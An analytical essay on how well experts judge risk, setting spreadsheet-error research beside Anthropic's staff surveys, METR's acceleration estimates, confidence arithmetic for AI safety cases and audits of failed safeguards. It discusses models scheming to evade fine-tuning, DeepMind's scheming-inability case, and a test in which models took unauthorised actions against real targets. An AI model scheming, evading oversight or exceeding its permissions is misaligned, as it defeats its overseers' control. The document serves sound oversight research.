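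It is also unclear whether anyone ever learned the outcome. Someone would have had to spend three months building better tools for Opus 4.6 to find out what it could do with them. Anthropic began using an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on February 24, less than three weeks after publishing the system card. After that, it had little reason to test the limits of the older model.

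METR recommended surveying more people. This would give a better picture of what Anthropic's staff believe, but it would help much less in finding out what is true, because colleagues use the same tools, hear the same opinions and tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the opinions of n equally reliable people is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

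$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If people's errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 16 opinions count as 16 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as 1.9, and 100 opinions would count as only 2.0. Nobody knows the correlation among Anthropic's staff, but people who share an office and a model are unlikely to have unrelated errors.

### What a "yes" could cost

Panko's students could admit doubt freely, since a student who put the chance of an error at 90% would not have to fix the spreadsheet or explain the answer to anyone. At Anthropic, a "yes" could contribute to stricter safeguards, more work for colleagues and a slower release, as staff learned from the survey before they answered. Each person who answered "yes" also received a message asking them to clarify. If the company did this in every survey, staff might learn that they can avoid follow-up questions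 by answering "unlikely".

These pressures may not all favor the same answer. People who join a company partly because they worry about AI may want to raise the alarm early, and Anthropic had already committed to writing the additional risk analysis, so a "yes" had milder consequences than it could have had. Five of 16 people gave an alarming answer at first, which suggests that they felt free to. The survey doesn't show whether anyone else held back.

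A scoring rule such as Brier's is meant to solve this problem by rewarding people for stating what they really believe, but it only works if somebody eventually scores the answers. When people expect never to learn the outcome, an answer has only immediate consequences, such as an awkward conversation or a delayed release.

### From a survey to one officer's judgement

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, one person thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not contact these respondents this time, but wrote that it suspected "those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had before.

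Publishing the first answers was an improvement because it showed readers what staff had said before anyone questioned them. But Anthropic still expected to find mistakes only among the alarming answers, and it did not say whether a conversation might also have changed the minds of some of the other 13.

The survey also seems to have been too crude to detect a large change in the model. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6, but the share of people who gave an alarming answer was almost the same, at five of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview and five of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of the technical staff, the true share could have been anywhere from about 13% to 51%, so a survey this small can miss a big shift in opinion.

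By then Anthropic had changed its threshold. To meet it, a model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview met neither condition, mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer alone made this judgement, based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic called the judgement informed but admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to make clear to outsiders.

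One well-placed person may judge a model better than 18 people with uneven experience of it. But outsiders can't count or compare that person's reasons, so Anthropic published some examples of the model's failures. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to write a technical tutorial, requested fact-checking twice and still found errors. Such examples show that the model sometimes made mistakes a good researcher would catch. They don't show how often, because Anthropic picked them from reports of problems to illustrate the model's limits.

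### The August report and a threshold of two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) changed the threshold again. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model now crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's own contribution is a plausible cause of the speedup.

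This definition is easier to check than "drop-in replacement", because people can measure a rate of progress and argue about the result. But frequent changes make it harder to build up a record of how accurate the company's judgments are. Anthropic asked about a junior researcher in February and about its whole research staff or a doubling in April, and then redefined the doubling in the summer. Even if the right answers were later established, almost every one would be to a different question. Mowshowitz, writing about the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, a leading AI company will find a way to change or ignore the threshold. Some changes are surely improvements, but a company that keeps changing its threshold will never find out how often it misjudged the earlier ones.

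The August report also gave scores from a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz lists 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for its successor Mythos 5, and 62.8% for a model that Anthropic uses only internally. Unlike staff opinions, these scores let readers compare models on the same tasks, but readers would need other evidence to tell whether research is moving twice as fast.

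The public version of the report described the speed-up from AI as significant but "not yet" a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

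The public wording had the same fault as the "under 50%" option, since readers could see which side of a line the estimate fell on but not how close it was. An estimate of 1.2 would also be "not yet" a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered, those of July 15, was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

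### Measuring the pace of research

METR also examined the speed-up itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks from August to October, its staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work.

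METR's main measurement used an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
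| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

METR's assessment is stronger evidence than a staff survey because the assessors had not built the models and could see how much the answer depended on their choice of method. But some of their conclusions were still opinions that nobody can score. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which requires a judgement about how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) does note that METR said it was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

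Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence instead of Anthropic's.

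Since the threshold is two and the main estimate is 1.9, people can read the same result differently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The incentives in a filing differ from those in a staff survey, because a company that plays down a risk to investors can face lawsuits when the risk materialises. Anthropic may therefore be more willing to admit in the filing that it is close to the threshold.

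Some people had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The developers in METR's 2025 trial made the opposite mistake, thinking AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. The two findings are not directly comparable, because one concerns individual programmers and the other a whole company with newer models. Still, they suggest that people do not always overrate AI.

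A measured trend also lets people check earlier statements. In February, Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" over the previous year or so. METR's later figures suggest that the pace had already begun to rise by then. Anthropic had stated low confidence in its estimate, which was appropriate because only a few months of the faster progress were visible.

### Counting completed tasks

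A company could also record every research task that staff hand to its AI agents and count how many the agents complete. Anthropic took a first step by looking for real tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed, but it reported only that there were a significant number, not their share of all tasks.

Counting tasks provides many outcomes to compare with researchers' opinions, instead of only one, because each task succeeds or fails separately. If researchers wrote down their estimate of the chance of success before handing each task to an agent, the company could soon calculate how well calibrated they were and whether they could predict which tasks the agents would fail.

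However, the success rate depends on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. If they assign only tasks that seem suitable, the rate will overstate how well the agents would do on a junior researcher's whole workload. The rate will also understate how much the models have improved if researchers assign harder tasks as the models get better. Testing the agents on a random sample of all the work junior researchers do would avoid both problems, but it would mean giving them some tasks that seem hopeless.

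Surveys can still reveal things that task counts miss, such as whether a model has good judgement about which experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that a third party survey and interview staff, managers and leaders at AI companies, ideally using the same methods at each. This would reduce the pressure on staff to give the answer their employer wants and stop a company from choosing which answers to question. But staff might be less open with an outsider about confidential work.

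No AI company appears to have published its staff's probability estimates along with a score of their accuracy. Starting would not be difficult, because companies already test their models regularly and could compare predictions with the results. On Anthropic's compiler test, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 69% of the complex checks, Opus 4.6 passed 66% and Mythos Preview passed 77%. Before each test, engineers could have estimated the chance that the new model would beat the old one, and those who assumed that newer models always do better would have been wrong about Opus 4.6. Engineers who are well calibrated about test scores might still be overconfident about whether a model could replace a researcher. But if a company found its engineers overconfident even about its own tests, it would have good reason not to base a safety verdict on their opinions.

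## Confidence in the parts and in the whole: spreadsheet cells and safety-case claims

An engineer can hold two inconsistent beliefs about the same piece of work, and an outsider can sometimes notice the inconsistency without knowing whether the work contains a fault. Panko found an example in his warning experiment. Students estimated the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5% on average, and the estimate was almost the same whether or not he had warned them.

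Panko's model solutions had 42 cells for the income statement and 25 for the wall bid. If each of N cells has a chance e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$E = 1 - (1 - e)^N$$

At 12.5% per cell, this gives 99.6% for the income statement and 96.5% for the wall. The students' average estimates for whole spreadsheets never went above 60%. (Panko's paper prints a plus sign inside the bracket, which would make the chance of an error in the income statement about minus 14,000%. His percentages are correct, so this is only a misprint.)

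The formula can also convert the chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet into a chance per cell. Before building the income statement, unwarned students put the chance of an error at 40%, which implies a chance per cell of 1 − 0.6^(1/42), or about 1.2%. The same calculation converts the actual error rates into rates per cell.

| | Whole income statement | Per cell | Whole wall bid | Per cell |
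|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' estimate for one cell | 99.6% | 12.5% | 96.5% | 12.5% |
| Unwarned students' estimate for the whole, before building | 40% | 1.2% | 34% | 1.6% |
| Unwarned students' actual errors | 85% | 4.4% | 52% | 2.9% |

The students' 12.5% estimate of the chance of an error in a cell was too high, although Panko calls it "shockingly low". In the earlier experiments of his own that he lists, between 1.1% and 5.6% of cells were wrong. He suggests that poor statistical thinking may be at the root of overconfidence, but better arithmetic alone would not have made the students accurate. If they had calculated the risk to the wall bid from their estimate for a cell, their answer would have been 44 points too high instead of 18 points too low.

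### Did the students contradict themselves?

A 12.5% risk of error per cell and a 40% risk for the whole spreadsheet can both be right if errors come in clusters. A student who misreads the rent, for example, may get several cells wrong at once. If errors always occurred together, a 12.5% risk in each cell would mean a 12.5% risk for the whole spreadsheet.

Errors on the wall task seem to cluster only a little. In Panko's study with Sprague, experienced MBA students made errors in 1.1% of cells. If errors were independent across 25 cells, 24% of spreadsheets would contain at least one, which matches the observed share. Less experienced MBA students made errors in 2.1% of cells, so the expected share was 41%, compared with 35% observed.

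Averages can also make a group look inconsistent when none of its members is. Suppose three-quarters of the students had put the chance of an error in a cell at 1% and the rest at 47%, for an average of 12.5%. If every student had then calculated the risk to the income statement correctly, their answers would have averaged 51%, between the unwarned students' 40% and the warned students' 60%. It is hard to believe that a quarter of the students expected nearly half their cells to be wrong, but only comparing each student's two answers could show who was inconsistent.

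### The same arithmetic in a safety case

Barrett and colleagues encountered the problem of many small risks when they tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case. They used a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A safety case in this form consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. An argument may also need a side-claim, which states a condition it depends on. Reviewers then look for defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine a claim if justified. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it. Assessors put numbers on the remaining doubt only after these checks.

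Barrett and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical company that claims it can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This claim rests on three smaller ones: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within five, and the company will shut the system down within one more. A side-claim is that no time is lost between these steps. Each smaller claim also has its own evidence and its own side-claim, for example that a shutdown drill was realistic. One defeater is evidence that the company would not follow its shutdown procedure under pressure.

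That makes seven components, namely three judgements about evidence and four side-claims. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to combine them. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each component, which is correct if they are independent:

$$P(\text{claim}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the chances that each component is false and gives a minimum for the overall confidence:

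$$P(\text{claim}) \geq 1 - \left[(1-p_1) + (1-p_2) + \dots + (1-p_n)\right]$$

The doubts add up exactly when no two of them can both be true. Barrett and colleagues give independence as the condition, but independence leads to the product rule. The minimum holds however the doubts are related.

With made-up confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence, and some doubt about the side-claims, the product rule gave about 20%. The sum of doubts came to more than 100%, so the minimum was zero. Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each of the seven components to be 95% confident overall:

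$$p^7 = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.9927 \qquad\qquad 1 - 7(1-p) = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.9929$$

Both rules require about 99.3% confidence in each component. An assessor who was 95% confident in each would be only 70% confident overall under the product rule, and at least 65% confident under the other rule.

Real cases are much bigger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates typical sizes from six published cases, which had 110 pieces of evidence on average. If a safety claim needed all 110 to be right, and their chances of being wrong were independent, 99.3% confidence in each would give 46% confidence in the claim. Reaching 95% would take about 99.95% confidence in each piece, or a 1 in 2,100 chance that it is wrong.

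### How safety claims differ from cells

A researcher can compare each spreadsheet cell with the right answer. Some safety claims are just as easy to check, such as the claim that a model scored below a baseline on a test. But the claim that a company would shut its system down within a day is a forecast of what executives would do when a shutdown is expensive. A successful drill is some evidence for that forecast, but hardly enough for 99.3% confidence.

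Safety claims are also more likely to fail together. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may be responsible for monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. If that team is overstretched, all three may fail at once. When a claim needs every component to hold, this overlap makes the overall confidence higher than the product rule suggests, because the failures occur in fewer situations. Seven components at 95% each give 70% if they are independent, but 95% if they always fail together. The overall claim may also hold even if one of the smaller claims fails. For example, if staff revise the safety case in three days instead of five, the company has more time for the shutdown.

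Every extra cell is another place for a spreadsheet to go wrong, but a longer safety case may just state doubts that a shorter one leaves out. Both rules give a lower result whenever someone adds a claim that is less than certain, so a company could raise its calculated confidence by deleting claims. To correct for this, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed letting assessors adjust the result upwards for a more careful argument, but Barrett and colleagues note that this adds another subjective judgement.

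In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low results that hardly depend on the structure of the argument. In their new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several parts. If two independent lines of argument support the same claim, for example, they multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. Suppose engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an analysis of the code itself. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and the confidence rises to 99.5%.

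The 99.5% figure holds only if the two lines of evidence are independent. If the engineers are only 90% sure of this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. That seems too low, because even if the two lines overlap completely and the second adds nothing, the engineers still have the 95% from testing. Giving 99.5% a weight of 0.9 and 95% a weight of 0.1 results in about 99%.

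For claims about different situations, Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average. If 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the safeguards is 90%, 95% and 80%, the overall figure is 90.5%. Averaging is reasonable if only one of the situations will arise, but it would be badly wrong for a claim that everything works. It would give 87.5% confidence in a spreadsheet with a 12.5% risk of error in each cell, even though that spreadsheet almost certainly contains an error.

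The seven-day claim needs detection, revision and shutdown to happen in turn, so the new formulas help it little. They look more promising for the safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both stealth as good as the best humans' and a basic awareness of its situation, and that this model lacks at least one of these. If an assessor were 90% sure that it lacked the stealth and 80% sure that it lacked the awareness, and these judgements were independent, the chance that it had both would be only 2%.

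But that calculation assumes that severe harm requires both abilities. A team led by Stephen Barrett challenged this assumption in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers. Nobody had to hide anything, because the update went out through a trusted channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it. If the assessor were only 70% sure that harm requires both abilities, the argument would justify 69% confidence, not 98%.

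### Language models in the experts' roles

Either rule needs an estimated probability for each component. Barrett and colleagues tried to make these estimates less dependent on individual opinion with a Delphi procedure, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, sees a summary of everyone's answers and then revises its estimates. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which they assigned 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The procedure stopped once the standard deviation of the panel's answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. For the final estimate, they gave more weight to the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

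To test the procedure, Barrett and colleagues gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although the humans had made their final predictions later and with more information. The panel was more likely to be wrong when it disagreed more, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

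The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in a cyber safety case was justified. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. It gave the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, 19%. Over ten runs of the procedure, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

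This agreement shows that the procedure is reproducible, but a reproducible procedure can still be consistently wrong. All 50 experts were the same model, so they could share its mistakes, as colleagues in one office can. Giving more weight to experts who rarely changed their answers favors stubborn experts as much as knowledgeable ones. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters did, and such forecasts can be well calibrated but not very useful.

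The Metaculus test is a sensible start, much like scoring human experts on questions with known answers. But Metaculus questions have clear outcomes, and several of the defeaters don't. For example, it is unclear what would make "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" false. A better model might give better forecasts, but that wouldn't help with a question that has no definite answer.

If the eight defeaters were independent, the panel's estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 3,700 that none was justified. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of these doubts before relying on such a safety case, so this figure applies only to the unrevised version. Anyone who read the eight estimates and still felt fairly confident in that version would be making the same kind of mistake as a student who accepts a 12.5% risk in every cell.

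### The dispute over putting numbers on safety arguments

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), made the best-known case against such calculations in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They looked for examples in which each of 12 techniques would give an implausible answer, and found at least one for nine of them. For the other three, they had no worked example they could adapt fairly. Some techniques hid missing evidence or evidence against a claim, and some gave different results depending on how broadly the analyst happened to define a hazard.

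Average confidence can hide a missing safeguard. If a company is 99% confident in its safeguards against nine hazards and has no safeguard against a tenth, its average confidence is still 89%.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques worked. Most of the papers offered a single example with a plausible result. One reported an experiment in which 31 master's students judged short arguments, but the researchers used the same data to set up and test the technique. Another reported a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did. Many practitioners are also sceptical. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

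Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, people understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to a disastrous decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, partly because assessors must check the logic and resolve the defeaters before calculating anything. A hazard with no safeguard should therefore stop the process before anyone takes an average. But avoiding known counterexamples is a lower standard than the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

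The defenders also make only limited claims for the numbers. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides by Rushby about software for Assurance 2.0, states that numerical doubt helps assessors keep track of the weak and strong parts of an argument, but is not for overall decisions. The software colours each part accordingly. Barrett and colleagues likewise found that reliable numbers were hard to get, but that trying to produce them could improve a safety case.

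The review of DeepMind's safety case gives this defence mixed support. The reviewers graded the evidence in words, such as "moderate" or "weak" confirmation, because numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the process made them examine it from several angles, but that the results were "not directly useful". The reviewers found their strongest objections by looking for counterexamples and alternative arguments, which doesn't require numbers.

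Newer work tries to make the numbers more informative. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, divide an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

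If the starting point was 50%, eight successful tests and no failures give an expected probability of 90%, and so do 89 successes and nine failures. But the uncertainty is 20% in the first case and 2% in the second, so a manager can see that more testing might change the first estimate a lot. The formulas assume that the tests are relevant, though, so a thousand passes on an irrelevant test would make the uncertainty look tiny.

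Numerical methods also take time. Diemert and Weber estimate that applying one of three such methods to a case with about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours. That is reasonable for a major AI model, but the estimate assumes an average of five minutes for each judgement about evidence. Few people could tell in five minutes whether they should be 99% or 99.95% confident, and in a case with 110 pieces of evidence, that difference could decide the result.

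### Asking about both the parts and the whole

A company can use the arithmetic to check whether its engineers' opinions are consistent, even if nobody trusts the final number. It would ask each engineer how confident they are in the whole safety claim, then in each part, and compare the answers. This check needs no ground truth, so a company could do it before releasing a model.

The engineers first have to agree on how the parts fit together, because the calculation for seven steps that must all work differs from the one for two independent arguments for the same claim. Suppose the claim is true only if all seven parts hold, and an engineer is 95% confident in each.

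| Engineer's confidence in the whole | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Above 95% | A contradiction, because the whole can't be more likely than any one part |
| Between about 70% and 95% | The parts tend to fail together, and the engineer should be able to explain why |
| About 70% | The parts are roughly independent |
| Below 65% | The engineer has a doubt that isn't on the list |

The last row may be the most useful. The parts of a safety case cover only the risks somebody thought of, much as a spreadsheet has no cell for a cost its builder forgot. An engineer who is less confident in the whole than their confidence in the parts allows may have noticed a missing risk without being able to name it. A manager who tells this engineer to correct the arithmetic could lose that warning.

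A mismatch between the two answers needs explaining, but it does not show which one to change. Panko's students were too pessimistic about single cells and too optimistic about whole spreadsheets, so changing either answer to fit the other would have left them wrong. Consistent answers can also be badly calibrated. A student who estimated the risk of error at 1.2% per cell and 40% for the income statement would have passed the consistency check, although 85% of the unwarned students got the statement wrong.

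Engineers could also game the check. Anyone who knows the company wants 95% overall can write 99.3% for each of the seven parts. Asking for the overall figure first, and having different people judge the parts, would make this harder. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that outside reviewers ask a developer for its confidence in the main claim, or at least for the parts it considers weakest, ideally after the reviewers have formed their own view of the weak points. Reviewers could ask for both, since a developer that names a weak part but is very confident in the whole would have to explain why the weakness doesn't matter.

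The executive who makes the final decision could answer the same questions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a safety case, especially one written with AI, can look coherent when nobody at the company properly understands it. The researchers propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. A simple addition would be to tell the executive that confidence in the shutdown procedure has dropped from 95% to 60%, and ask how confident they now are in the seven-day claim. If they still answer 90%, they have not understood that the claim depends on the shutdown.

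## Checking verdicts afterwards: spreadsheet audits and faults found in AI safeguards

Comparing an engineer's answers can reveal a contradiction, but only an outside check can show which answer was wrong. Panko knew the right answers to his students' tasks, but a company builds a spreadsheet to work out something it doesn't already know. The nearest substitute for an answer key is an audit, in which someone other than the builder searches the formulas and inputs for mistakes, or rebuilds the spreadsheet and compares the results.

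### What auditors found in working spreadsheets

Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, collected seven audits of spreadsheets that organisations were actually using.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | "Serious errors" | 21% |
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | Errors large enough to require more tax | 11% |
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | Wrong cells | 100% |
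| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | Results off by at least 5% | 91% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | "Major errors" | 91% |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | Wrong cells | 100% |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | Errors large enough to require more tax | 86% |

The four audits from 1997 onwards found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets. Panko's 2016 review leaves out the two oldest audits and adds one from 2001, in which all 30 spreadsheets had errors. That brings the share with errors to 94% of 85 spreadsheets.

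The average across all seven audits in the table is only 24%, because Butler's first audit supplied most of the spreadsheets. Butler's two audits used the same definition of an error, yet the first found errors in 11% of spreadsheets and the second in 86%. Panko attributes this to the methods used in most of the older audits, which were unlikely to catch a majority of errors. The seven spreadsheets in the later audit may also have been unusually bad, but the contrast shows how much an audit's result can depend on how thoroughly the auditors check.

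None of these audits gives an error rate for spreadsheets in general. Commercial firms checked 45 of the 54 newer spreadsheets, and clients are more likely to pay for an audit of a file that is large, important or already under suspicion. Butler's seven were spreadsheets UK taxpayers submitted with their taxes. On the other hand, the audits defined errors in ways that left many out. Coopers & Lybrand did not count a result that was 4% off, and Butler did not count a mistake that made someone pay too much tax.

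The audits also measured how often individual cells were wrong. Hicks and Lukasik found original errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells, not far from the laboratory average of 3.9%. Butler's later audit found them in about 0.4% of formulas. If errors are independent, 36 cells at that rate have a 13% chance of containing one, and it takes about 180 cells to reach an even chance, so Panko goes too far in arguing that even this rate makes errors likely in a spreadsheet of a few dozen cells. But many working spreadsheets are much larger. The 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas that emerged from the legal case against the energy company Enron had over 2,200 formulas each on average, though many of those formulas were copies of one another.

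So professionals' spreadsheets often contain errors, as students' do, but the audits don't show how overconfident the professionals were. Panko lists Davies and Ikin among the researchers who found that people were highly confident in spreadsheets that turned out to contain errors. But high confidence, like "quite confident" in the 1987 experiment, is not a probability, so it can't be scored.

### What a clean audit is worth

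People inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, according to Panko's 2016 review. In one of these experiments, experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than others but found no more errors. In another, by Anderson, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest ones, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Teams of professional programmers who inspect code line by line find around 80% of errors, while programmers inspecting alone find 20% to 40%.

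An audit that finds an error has settled the question, but one that finds nothing has not. Suppose a share π of spreadsheets contain one error each, and an auditor has a chance d of finding it. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the spreadsheet is wrong anyway is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

| Chance that the auditor finds the error | Still wrong after a clean audit, if 90% were wrong before | Still wrong, if 10% were wrong before |
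|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 9% |
| 50% | 82% | 5% |
| 80% | 64% | 2% |

A clean audit is more reassuring when a bad spreadsheet would contain several errors, because the auditor would have had to miss them all. It is least reassuring for errors that nearly everyone misses, such as omissions.

These misses also distort any calibration score that treats an audit as the truth, and they tend to make engineers look better calibrated than they are. Suppose engineers give each of 100 safeguards a 10% chance of being faulty, 20 are faulty, and auditors find half of the faults. The audit then reports ten faulty safeguards, and the engineers look perfectly calibrated although they underestimated the risk by half. The company can recover the true figure of 20 by dividing the ten faults by the 50% detection rate, but only if it knows that rate, perhaps from planting faults of its own.

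### A filter that was off for eleven months

AI companies have begun to publish faults they found in their own safeguards after declaring the risks low. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models on these platforms during that time. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report.

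Record-keeping failed as well as oversight. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the log of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. An empty log looks the same whether the filter is off or nobody has asked for anything dangerous. But the contractors included red-teamers, whose job is to try to get harmful answers, so a working filter should have flagged something fairly often. Anyone who had written down how many flags to expect would have had a reason to investigate when none arrived.

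The gap closed in April 2026. That month, an outside tip exposed a separate failure on the same platforms, where a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web does not link the tip to the discovery of the missing filters.

To find out whether anybody had exploited the fault, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either good or bad purposes.

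This review is reassuring to the extent that Sonnet 5 catches misuse. Anthropic could estimate how often it does from the red-teaming sessions, since it knows those contractors were asking for harmful material and can count how many of their transcripts the model missed. The random sample is also small, so finding no misuse in its thirty transcripts is compatible with misuse in up to about one in ten of the flagged red-teaming transcripts.

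Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Panko's students seem to have grown more confident as they caught errors, whereas Anthropic more soundly treated catching this one as a reason to be less confident.

### Why the ratings changed

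*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's 186-page report, reports that two of the company's four risk ratings rose from "very low" to "low". One covers help with known biological and chemical weapons. The other covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning a model that causes catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions.

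Anthropic retroactively raised its weapons risk rating for February 2026 from "very low" to low because its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Both ratings describe the same models at the same date, so the change can't reflect a rise in risk. This is the closest thing here to an auditor finding a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but it is weaker evidence because Anthropic made both judgements and nobody knows the true risk.

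The August report also covers newer and more capable models, so its higher misalignment rating does not mean that February's was wrong. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In one such test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave several models internet access and ran the same challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

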